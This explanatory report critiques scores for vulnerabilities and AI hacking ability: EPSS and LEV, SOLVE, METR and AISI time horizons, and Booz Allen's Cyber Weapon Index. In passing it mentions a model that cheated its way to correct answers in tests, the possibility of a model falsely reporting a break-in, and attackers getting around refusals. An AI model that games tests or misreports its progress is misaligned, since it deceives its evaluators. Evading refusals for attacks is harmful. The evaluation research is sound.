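The developers describe EPSS as "pre-threat intelligence", for use when nobody knows whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. FIRST advises users to ignore the score once they have evidence of attacks. The model learns from past attacks during training, but the daily scores don't take a flaw's recent attacks into account, for two reasons. When the developers tried including them, the model gave very low scores to any flaw without a recorded attack, even though sensors might have missed attacks on it. Including them would also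 have revealed attack data that its donors sell.

This explains why a score can stay low after an attack becomes public, but not why so many scores were low beforehand, when EPSS is supposed to be most useful.

A better explanation is that the 2022 test mostly covered flaws that attackers exploit repeatedly. Almost 8,000 flaws had recorded attacks in that one month, compared with 12,243 in the whole six and a half years of data, so most of the 8,000 must have been familiar targets. EPSS was good at picking these out, but the test gives much less evidence that it can pick out a flaw that attackers are about to use for the first time. A company would do best to fix the relevant flaws in the KEV catalogue first and use EPSS to rank the rest.

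### NIST's proposal for Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities

Mell and Spring propose using past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that sensors have already detected an attack on a flaw. They call this estimate LEV, for Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, and suggest using it to check how complete a KEV list is.

The calculation starts with the probability of no attack. If a flaw had an EPSS score of 0.10 in each of three consecutive 30-day periods, the probability of getting through all three without an attack is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The probability of at least one attack is therefore 27.1%. In general:

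LEV = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> are the EPSS scores at the start of each period, and the last one is reduced if its period is shorter than 30 days. Many small probabilities can combine into a large one. For example, a flaw in SupportCandy, a plugin for WordPress websites, had no EPSS score above 0.16 in 20 periods, but its LEV was 0.70.

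Mell and Spring present LEV as a lower bound. They reason that attackers tend to return to flaws they have used before and that EPSS ignores this, so the true probabilities must be at least as high as the EPSS scores. But the LEV formula requires the probability of an attack on a flaw that has had none so far. According to FIRST, an EPSS score is an estimate for when nobody knows whether there have been recent attacks. It is therefore an average over flaws that attackers already use and flaws that they don't, and is probably too high for the flaws they don't use.

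Suppose 100 flaws all have a score of 0.05 for 20 periods. If attackers choose five at random each period, they will have attacked about 64 of the flaws at least once by the end. If they choose the same five every period, they will have attacked only those five. In both cases, the scores are perfectly calibrated and LEV is 64%.

Mell and Spring's method gave an expected total of 39,925 exploited flaws, or 14.6% of all CVEs, more than three times the number that Jacobs and colleagues' sensors had recorded. Mell and Spring attribute the high figures for older flaws to the weaker early versions of EPSS, and for CVEs published since March 2023 they got only 1.5%. Repeated attacks on the same flaws could be another reason for the high figures.

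"Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities" acknowledges that the margin of error of its metric, LEV, is unknown, and NIST has asked companies with data on attacks to help measure it. The paper also warns against using LEV in place of a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). Even a list of every flaw with an LEV above 0.1 contained no more than 60% of the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue.

### From a global probability to one organisation

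Shaffer and Voicu try to fill a different gap by adjusting EPSS scores for a company's own defences. Their model estimates a hazard, which is the expected number of exploitation events per day:

1. Estimate how often each defence blocks an attack. The model starts with experts' opinions and updates them with test results by Bayes' rule. For example, if the company starts with no opinion and a defence then blocks 15 of 20 simulated attacks, the estimate is 16/22, or 73%.
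2. Reduce the EPSS score accordingly. If a flaw has a score of 0.10 and the relevant defence blocks 70% of attacks, the remaining probability is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03.
3. Convert the 30-day probability *P* into a daily hazard with the formula −ln(1 − *P*)/30. For 0.03, this is about 0.001 events per day.
4. Add up the hazards of all the flaws on all the company's machines.
5. Recalculate the total for each possible fix, and start with the fix that lowers it most.

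The model can also let a flaw's hazard fall with age. Shaffer and Voicu fitted the rate of decline to the time between a flaw's publication and its entry in the KEV catalogue. With a rate near the steeper end of the range they suggest, the hazard after 90 days is about a tenth of its first-day level.

Grouping the work by fix is useful because one update can remove many flaws. In an invented example with about 3,000 machines, upgrading OpenSSL removed 2,249 vulnerability instances and a macOS update removed 3,901. But the OpenSSL upgrade reduced the hazard by more than twice as much, because it protected servers that attackers could reach from the internet.

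The totals are much less believable than the ranking. In the same example, five fixes remove 29 expected exploitation events per day, a rate that would be catastrophic for a real company. The figure is so high because the model applies the EPSS score to each machine separately, although the score is the probability of an attempt anywhere in the world. Shaffer and Voicu acknowledge that they could not fully convert global probabilities into local ones, and suggest training a model on attacks the organisation itself has observed.

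Adding up hazards also assumes that attacks on different flaws are independent. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of 15 flaws in one piece of web software, each with a 2% chance of exploitation. The chance that at least one is exploited is 26% if the attacks are independent, but about 2% if effectively either all the flaws are exploited or none are.

### AI-written exploits

EPSS assumes that attackers will keep choosing flaws much as they did in the training data. AI could weaken that assumption, especially for published exploit code, the most influential group of inputs in version 3. If attackers can use AI to write an exploit for almost any flaw, they no longer need to wait for someone to publish one. AI could also fill public sites with exploit code that no attacker ever uses. In either case, published code would predict attacks less accurately until the developers retrained EPSS on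 newer data.

Empirical Security's *Latest version of the industry's leading exploitation prediction model* (2026) explains that the developers trained version 5 of EPSS partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind". Mythos is the Anthropic model that led security teams to expect a flood of new vulnerabilities. Version 5 also sorts published exploit code better than earlier versions did. Empirical Security reports that Anthropic has recommended EPSS to security teams.

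The published test results can't show whether AI has changed attackers' choices. Version 3 scored 0.78 in December 2022, and version 5 scored 0.633 in May 2026 on what appears to be the same measure. Prediction may have become harder, but the developers had also added new kinds of attack data, and the share of CVEs under attack had fallen from about 4% to 2.5%. A lower share reduces the score on this measure even if the model is just as good. A direct test would compare the model's calibration on flaws with AI-written exploits to its calibration on other flaws. The attack records described for version 3 would not be enough for that, because they contain only a CVE number and a date, not who or what wrote the exploit.

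## Scoring the difficulty of hacking tasks

The developers of EPSS can test it against the attacks that sensors record. Evaluators of AI models instead see whether a model succeeds or fails at each hacking task. A success rate of 70% means little on its own, because all the tasks may have been easy, so evaluators also need to score how difficult each task is.

### Difficulty and severity

The difficulty of a task is how much skill, effort or time a person needs to complete it. A flaw can be easy to exploit and very damaging, or hard to exploit and harmless:

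- Heartbleed was easy to exploit, and the damage could include the theft of a website's private keys.
- DownUnderCTF, an Australian hacking competition, had a task in 2023 that none of the 2,073 registered teams solved in 48 hours. A team that solved it would have gained only a "flag", a secret string of characters that proves the solver broke in and has no other use.

Contests like this are known as capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, and many tests of AI models reuse their tasks.

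An easier attack gets a higher CVSS score but a lower difficulty score. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw with high attack complexity can't score above 9.0, whereas only the best hackers should be able to solve a task with a difficulty above 9.0.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, compares a harmful outcome to a gate that an attacker needs a ladder to reach. The height of the gate represents how hard the outcome is for that attacker to achieve. Neither the gate's height nor a difficulty score measures how much damage the outcome would do.

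### What SOLVE rates

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* presents a system for scoring the difficulty of hacking tasks. SOLVE stands for Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits, and the version presented, 0.5, is a public draft from 2025. Irregular wanted to be able to say, for example, that a model consistently solves tasks at level 3, struggles at level 5 and can't solve those at level 7. It also wanted to avoid paying people to attempt every task.

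SOLVE rates a complete challenge, including what the solver is given and what they have to achieve. It can't score Heartbleed by itself, because the difficulty depends on whether the solver is looking for any bug in OpenSSL or attacking a particular server. An example of a challenge it can score is a 2014 competition task in which teams had to read a flag that the designers had put in the memory of a server with the Heartbleed flaw. A hint would make that task easier. A task is harder if the program under attack has few privileges, because the solver then needs another step to take control of the machine.

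The scorer answers questions about four components:

| Component | What makes a task harder |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | Code that is hard to read, complex or long, or that gives an attacker many places to try |
| Vulnerability discovery | A complicated flaw, several types of flaw, or a flaw that depends on different programs interacting |
| Exploit development | Complicated attack logic, several techniques, or a lot of extra code to deliver the attack |
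| Expert knowledge | The need for specialist knowledge, for example of cryptography |

Each component gets a score from 0 to 10, and a formula combines the four.

### How the components combine

The formula is a "smooth maximum", which keeps the total close to the score of the hardest component. This suits hacking tasks, because a solver who can't do the hardest part usually fails the whole task. An average would understate the difficulty of a task with three easy components and one that is nearly impossible.

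Irregular later extended SOLVE into a system called SOLVE+, which it says combines scores in the same way, and published the formula for that. With four components it would be:

Score = ln(*e*<sup>*c*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*c*<sub>2</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*c*<sub>3</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*c*<sub>4</sub></sup> − 3)

Here *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>4</sub> are the component scores, *e* is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting 3 makes a task with four zeros score 0.

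Suppose a task scores 3 for code analysis, 7 for vulnerability discovery, 5 for exploit development and 1 for expert knowledge.

1. Raise *e* to the power of each score, which gives 20.1, 1,096.6, 148.4 and 2.7.
2. Add these up and subtract 3, which gives 1,264.8.
3. Take the natural logarithm, which gives 7.1.

The average of the four components is only 4.0. The formula would give 8.4 if all four were 7, and 11.4 if all four were 10. Irregular describes SOLVE as running from 0 to 10, so it presumably caps or rescales the highest results.

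The calculation treats each extra point as multiplying the difficulty by about 2.7. The formula would add up working hours correctly if the component scores were logarithms of those hours, but the scores come from scorers' judgements, and Irregular offers no measurements to show that a point multiplies difficulty by that much. The objection to arithmetic on ordered labels therefore applies to SOLVE as well.

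Disagreement between scorers affects the total most when it concerns the hardest component, vulnerability discovery. If a second scorer rated that component 6 instead of 7, the total would fall from 7.1 to 6.3. The total would still round to 7.1 if they instead lowered the rating for an easy component, such as code analysis, from 3 to 2.

That change would also move the task from Hard to Medium. SOLVE keeps the CVSS boundaries of 4.0, 7.0 and 9.0 but names the bands Easy, Medium, Hard and Expert. The CVSS committee chose those boundaries to sort flaws by severity, so there is no particular reason to expect them to suit difficulty. Irregular's own test library uses five levels based on SOLVE scores, starting with "strawman" tasks that check whether a model can follow simple instructions.

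### How SOLVE compared with competition results

To test SOLVE, Irregular scored 16 tasks from the 2023 DownUnderCTF and compared the scores with three other measures. The tasks came from four categories and varied widely in difficulty. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Compared with | R² |
|---|---|
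| Difficulty stated by the task's authors, from Beginner (1) to Hard (4) | 0.79 |
| Number of teams that solved the task (logarithm) | 0.83 |
| Time until the first team solved it (logarithm) | 0.72 |

On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 teams to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000. For the task that nobody solved, Irregular set the first solve time at 48 hours, the full length of the competition. The last two measures had an R² of 0.88 with each other. Irregular treats this as the highest R² any predictor could be expected to achieve.

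SOLVE did well by that standard. The test also used people's actual results, whereas NIST's test of the CVSS formula used only experts' opinions. But the test covered only 16 tasks, and by a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the figure of 0.83 runs from about 0.57 to 0.94. Irregular also picked the tasks itself and doesn't report whether the scorers knew the competition results.

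Irregular describes SOLVE's predictions as comparable to the authors' simple labels, so the extra work may not make them more accurate. SOLVE's intended benefits are identifying which part of a task is hard and allowing comparisons between tasks from different sources. A test on a single competition can't confirm that the comparisons work.

Irregular is open about SOLVE's limits. Besides possible disagreement between experts, it lists these:

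- A scorer has to know the flaw and the intended solution, which takes time to study. Nobody can score a task whose flaw is still unknown.
- The questions are subjective, and in practice scorers answer many of them by comparing one task with another.
- The total doesn't show which skills a task needs.
- SOLVE covers only tasks where the solver can read the code. It doesn't cover simulated attacks on networks or writing malicious software.
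- Irregular has not yet compared scores with the results of many people at different skill levels.
- Some parts of the formulas have too much or too little effect. Making code unreadable, for example, hardly raises the score for code analysis.
- Unusual tasks can get scores that don't match experts' intuition. A few of the 16 competition tasks were clear outliers.
- A task that is hard for people may not be hard for AI models.

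### SOLVE+ and attacks with many steps

A real intrusion involves more than finding and exploiting a flaw in code. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* (2026) keeps those two abilities and adds four more: gathering intelligence, avoiding detection, manipulating people, and planning. It divides the six into 21 sub-capabilities, each with a written scale. For breadth of intelligence gathering, a task might score 1 if it takes a single scan of an address the solver already has, and it scores 10 if the target is hardened and actively works against attempts to study it.

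These descriptions should help scorers agree, and Irregular has a colleague review the scores before it uses a new scenario. But Irregular gives no figures on how closely scorers agree.

The scorer divides an attack into steps and rates each one. The smooth maximum combines the ratings within each step into a step score, then combines the step scores into a score for the attack. The scorer then adds a fifth of the planning score, once for the whole attack, so planning can contribute at most two points.

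Irregular's example is a ten-step imitation of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step, using stolen credentials to reach a second computer, scores 3.4, so every step is Easy. But the whole attack scores 5.4, which is Medium. The ten steps combined contribute about 4.6 of that, and planning adds the other 0.8 (a fifth of 4.2).

It makes sense for ten easy steps in a row to score higher than one, but the total also depends on how finely the scorer divides the attack. Five steps that score 3.0 each combine to give 4.6. If another evaluator splits each step in two and rates each half 3.0, the total rises to 5.3, although the attack is the same.

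In an earlier notice, also called *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular warned that the single combined score "may be misleading", because tasks with similar scores can require very different abilities. It recommended using the scores for individual abilities instead. The later article reports a step-by-step profile alongside the total, but Irregular's clients may well quote the total alone, just as CVSS users often quote a score without its vector.

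### First solve time

Evaluators can also measure difficulty by letting people attempt the tasks. Cybench, a set of AI tests from Stanford University, uses tasks from four CTF competitions. It measures each task's difficulty by its first solve time, the time from the task's release in the competition to the first correct solution.

Anyone with the competition's records can check this figure, and it doesn't depend on a scorer's opinion. But it measures only the fastest team's time, so it depends on who entered. A task that goes unsolved for six hours in a small student contest might be solved in one hour when hundreds of professional teams compete.

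First solve times also include time when nobody is working on the task. A team that starts five hours late and needs 30 minutes records a time of five and a half hours. Irregular notes that teams choose which tasks to try first, partly based on points, and may be asleep when a task appears. Some solutions also need a computer to run for a long time after the team has finished thinking. Measuring the first solve time of a new task requires another competition, which is expensive.

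Another problem with Cybench is that the best models now solve practically all of it, up from single-digit success rates about two years earlier, according to Irregular. A set of tasks can't distinguish between models that solve all of them, even if the tasks' difficulty ratings are accurate.

### Measuring difficulty in hours

The research non-profit METR expresses AI ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it. METR developed the method for software engineering, and others have applied it to hacking.

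Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the calculation. METR pays engineers to attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Models then attempt the same tasks, and a curve describes how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer:

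ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. If *t* is in minutes, a model with *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.5 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, because the right-hand side is 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0 at *t* = 64. Its 80% horizon is about 9 minutes, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

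The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for hacking at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or just under threefold growth a year.

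Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't measure their horizons precisely because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

Other groups' results aren't directly comparable with AISI's:

- Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, recalls finding a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models in June 2025, with a doubling time of about five months.
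- The research firm Lyptus Research worked with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, it found a 50% horizon of about three hours for the models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

The result also depends on how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, evaluators let the model use. Lyptus allowed two million per task. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed ten million for the tasks the model had failed. AISI allows 2.5 million so that it can compare old and new models. Without that limit, the newest models it tests succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon.

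### What hours add and what they assume

Unlike a SOLVE score, expert completion time is on a ratio scale, so nobody has to choose a weight for "Hard". Another evaluator can check the figure by timing different experts on the same task. Readers already know what an hour of expert work is.

But many of the hours are estimates. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on their estimates for the rest, while METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of its tasks. Even a measured time depends on who did the work. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that an error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's average also leaves out people who tried and failed, and accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

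The rate of progress is more reliable than the horizons, because an error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling times could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

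A more basic assumption is that doubling the human time always makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models could solve it, then compared that with the human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with time overall but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

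These results are for software tasks, so the flat stretch may be in a different place for hacking, or may not exist. But they show that hours can be a ratio scale for human work without being one for AI ability. Equal distances on a chart of horizons can therefore represent unequal gains in AI ability, even though every value is in hours.

### Is a task that is hard for people also hard for models?

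SOLVE, first solve time and expert hours all measure how hard a task is for people. Irregular chose this for SOLVE+ because difficulty for models is a "less established concept". But someone who uses such a score to describe a model assumes that roughly the same tasks are hard for models as for people.

For METR's software tasks, the time a task takes people is a good overall guide to whether a model will succeed. But Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found only a weak link for video-understanding tasks and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Hacking is more like software engineering than watching videos, so human time is probably of some use for scoring hacking tasks. AISI warns, however, that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard.

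Some of SOLVE's questions are likely to produce scores that don't match a task's difficulty for a model. Long code raises a task's score because a person may need days to read 50,000 lines, but a model can read them in minutes. If a model solves most tasks at level 7 and fails several at level 4, Irregular can't describe its ability with a single level. Irregular's published test compared SOLVE only with people's results. Irregular could also publish models' success rates at each SOLVE level, which would show how often models do better at a higher level than at a lower one.

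Experts have also misjudged how long a test would challenge models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route in.

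On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer". A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching for intruders, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The range was therefore somewhat easier than AISI intended, but the result was still a large advance.

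OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy. One model's complete failure and two others' complete success don't show how far apart the models are. Counting completed steps gives more detail. In a joint UK and US test in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. But this average counts every step as equally hard, although the step scores in Irregular's APT29 example range from 0.8 to 3.4.

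Evaluators could estimate difficulty from models' results alone, without relying on people, by using item-response theory, a method from educational testing. A task that few strong models solve would get a high difficulty score. This score would predict models' success better, but it would have no meaning outside the group of models tested, and nobody could score a new task until models had tried it.

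### Comparison with the errors of CVSS

| Problem with CVSS | SOLVE and SOLVE+ | First solve time | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People mistake the score for risk | Likely, given the 0 to 10 scale and similar bands | Less likely | Less likely, though a long horizon can sound like a measure of danger |
| Arithmetic on ordered labels | Repeated, but it matters mainly for the hardest component | Avoided | Avoided, unless people treat equal multiples of time as equal gains in ability |
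| The score depends on the scorer | Repeated | Avoided, but the score depends on which teams compete | Partly repeated, because many times are experts' estimates |
| Nobody can check the score against events | Partly avoided, with one small test | Avoided | Avoided where people have done the tasks |

Expert hours are the best of these measures for tracking progress, if evaluators publish the success rate and token limit and state which times they measured. SOLVE takes less work and can show why a task is hard, so it is more useful for designing a varied set of tests. Dropping the CVSS bands would remove one source of confusion without losing anything useful.

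Irregular could also check its formula against the hours experts need to solve tasks. If each extra point multiplies the difficulty by 2.7, it should multiply the time experts need by about as much. The company already has SOLVE scores and first solve times for the 16 competition tasks, which would allow a rough first test.

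## Ranking AI models with a single cyber score

A difficulty score describes a task, so to rank AI models, an evaluator has to turn each model's results on tasks into a score for that model. Those results depend on the model's knowledge and planning, the harness around it, and its refusals, which can vary with the tester's account.

A ranking usually shows only the model's name, so readers are likely to assume the score describes the model alone. The Cyber Weapon Index is useful for testing that assumption because its publisher, Booz Allen, also released evidence about harnesses and refusals.

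### How the Cyber Weapon Index works

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced the index on 2 September with results for 18 American and Chinese models. Each model controlled an attacking computer and issued commands one at a time, with no menu of tools or other supporting software. The index has two halves:

- The Vulnerability Research Score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software, which is in the form that computers run rather than the source code that programmers write. One test uses a small program with a planted flaw. The other uses a large software library with a real flaw that nobody had published.
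- The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far a model gets through an intrusion into a Windows-style company network. There are seven stages, from scanning the network to taking full administrative control. Models attempt the intrusion both with and without login details for the network.

The index is the plain average of the two:

Cyber Weapon Index = (Vulnerability Research Score + Kill Chain Attainment Score) / 2

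Booz Allen repeated each test and judged progress by network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, not by the models' own reports. This is one of the index's strengths, since a model can report a break-in that never happened. Even a correct answer may need checking against the logs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers an example from Irregular's tests of a Chinese model.

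The table shows some of the September results.

| Rank | Model | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Furthest stage | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Full control | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Full control | 49 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Moving to other computers | 46 |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Full control | 38 |
| 5 | Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Moving to other computers | 38 |
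| 6 | GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Full control | 37 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Obtaining passwords | 36 |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | Getting in | 13 |
| 18 | Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 9 | None | 4 |

A model that gets further into a network doesn't always get a higher intrusion score. GLM-5.2 took full control of the network but scored lower than Claude Opus 4.8, which got no further than obtaining passwords. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) was puzzled that several models had reached the objective although Booz Allen credited only one with completing the attack. Sanabria concluded from a second chart that a model has to succeed reliably to get full credit, and that the others had succeeded only occasionally.

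Booz Allen doesn't explain how many points each stage is worth. The stages have an order but no natural distances between them, so the intrusion score has the same weakness as other arithmetic on ordered labels.

The ranking changed quickly. Sanabria notes that a second model, GPT-6 Astra, completed the attack less than a week after the first results came out. By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had extended the index to 30 models, and three had reached what it calls "autonomous frontier capability". Claude Opus 5 ranked first and took full control in every attempt, with and without login details. The highest intrusion score for a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70.

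### How unlike models get the same score

Suppose two models have these scores, which are invented:

| | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Model Y | 20 | 80 | 50 |

Model X can find unknown flaws in software that thousands of companies use, but a skilled person would have to carry out most of the attack. Model Y finds few new flaws but can take over a poorly defended network without help. A software maker has more reason to worry about X, and a company with weak passwords has more reason to worry about Y, but neither can learn this from the average score of 50.

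The September ranking contains a real case. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 20 and 56, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 38 on both halves. Both have an index of 38. Their order would depend on the weights:

| Weight of finding flaws | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41.6 (4th) | 38.0 (7th) |
| 50% (the actual weight) | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 60% | 34.4 (6th) | 38.0 (4th) |

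Booz Allen offers no evidence that the two abilities are equally important. But the weights don't affect which model ranks first, because Claude Mythos had the highest score on both halves. Readers can trust a ranking more when one model beats another on every component. They can check this only if the evaluator publishes the component scores, as Booz Allen did in September.

### Scores with and without a harness

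Booz Allen also gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness and reports that it then "rivaled Claude Mythos' performance". Without a harness, Claude Sonnet 5 had ranked 15th. The firm concluded that organisations should assess the whole system, because cheap supporting software can make a weaker model much more dangerous.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a gap of 67 points, from 13 to 80. That is probably an exaggeration. Booz Allen didn't publish an index score for Sonnet 5 with the harness, but the model scored 0 for finding flaws, which is half of the index. If the harness had raised its intrusion score to Mythos's 86 and left the flaw-finding score unchanged, its index would have been 43, which would still have moved it from 15th to fourth.

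The choice of model may still matter. Booz Allen gives no result for Mythos with the same harness, and Mythos might have improved too. Booz Allen also hasn't tested Chinese models, or models that anyone can download, with harnesses designed to get the most out of them. But one large change is enough to show that the systems attackers would use may rank differently from the bare models.

Testing models without a harness puts them all in the same conditions, so a difference in scores doesn't come from one evaluator's better engineering. A CVSS base score leaves out the user's own systems for a similar reason. Both scores are easier to standardise as a result, but neither is enough to estimate the danger. An evaluator could publish a second score for each model, using the best of several harnesses, and state how much effort went into building them.

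### Scores of models that refuse

A refusal also changes what a test measures. In September, Booz Allen told models to attack a network stealthily. OpenAI's general model refused, but a version specialised for cybersecurity carried out the same task.

By October, every leading American developer whose models Booz Allen tested was restricting autonomous attacks. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack when Booz Allen had no specially authorised account. The index puts an asterisk next to models that refused, though they may still help to find flaws in compiled software.

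Suppose a model could score 80 on both halves but refuses every attack. It makes no progress through the network, so it scores 0 on that half and still scores 80 on the other. Its index is (80 + 0) / 2 = 40, which ranks it below a model that scores 45 on both. The 40 reflects what Booz Allen could get the model to do with its own account. An attacker who got around the refusals might get performance closer to 80.

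Refusals also complicate comparisons between countries. Booz Allen points out that American models held nine of the top ten places in October. If some American models scored low only because they refused, the American lead in ability is larger than the ranking shows. But China's GLM-5.3-Flash, in seventh place, runs on a user's own computer, where no provider can monitor or block it. For an attacker without special access, it could be more useful than a stronger model that refuses.

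The two uses need separate scores. One would measure the model's ability with refusals removed, which a developer can arrange for a trusted tester. The other would measure what an ordinary customer can get the model to do. If a tester can't obtain the first score, recording it as "not measured" would be more accurate than giving a low number.

### The case for a common measure

Booz Allen argues that most existing tests measure what a model knows, and that defenders need to know how far it can get in a real intrusion. It says repeated tests of American and foreign models under the same conditions would give early warning of dangerous abilities. It wants the US government to set up a national programme to run these tests, which would also cover harnesses and other parts of the system.

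The early results support part of this argument. The number of models that could complete the attack rose from one to three in under two months, and a shared test made the change visible. Sanabria is critical of the index but thinks tracking such changes is the reason to have it. Counting the models that reliably complete a defined attack also avoids the problems with the average.

Sanabria's main complaint is that Booz Allen left out the cost of running the attacks. An attack that costs tens of thousands of dollars may not interest criminals who have cheaper methods. Sanabria also suspects that nobody was trying to stop the models. Booz Allen calls the network "defended" and used intrusion sensors to verify results, but it doesn't report whether anyone responded to the alerts.

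Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the results. It announced the index together with Vellox Labs Guile, a product meant to disrupt AI attackers by manipulating what they see (Booz Allen, 2026). It also claims that such methods reduced attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to want another evaluator to repeat the tests.

A single score can be useful even if the average doesn't mean much. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a cyber score from the research group Epoch AI to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This comparison is based on when closed models reached the same score, so it doesn't require every point on the scale to represent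 an equal gain in ability.

### Counting the flaws a model finds

Another way to show what a model can do is to count the serious vulnerabilities it has found. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software and reports the flaws they find to each project's maintainers.

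The result depends heavily on what one counts. The largest figure below comes from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), and most of the others come from Anthropic's public dashboard of its open-source work (Anthropic, 2026).

| What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws verified through Project Glasswing, as of October | At least 129,000 |
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found in open-source software | 37,966 |
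| Possible flaws that outside security firms confirmed, out of 6,376 reviewed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| CVEs that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic | 442 |
| Flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger | 217 |

All the figures except the first date from early November. Some of these groups overlap only partly. Anthropic reported 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws to maintainers without having the outside firms check them, and warns that these may include false alarms.

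The ledger is a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers a critical review of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. Of 7,349 entries, 217 were marked as fixed and 4,866 more had gone to maintainers. Another 193 had not yet been reported, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

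VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the 217 fixes a "staggering failure" and notes that the ledger gained only 15 between September and November. But according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September, when the ledger listed 202. By November the dashboard listed 629, an increase of 208. The ledger may lag because Anthropic reveals most details of a flaw only after a waiting period.

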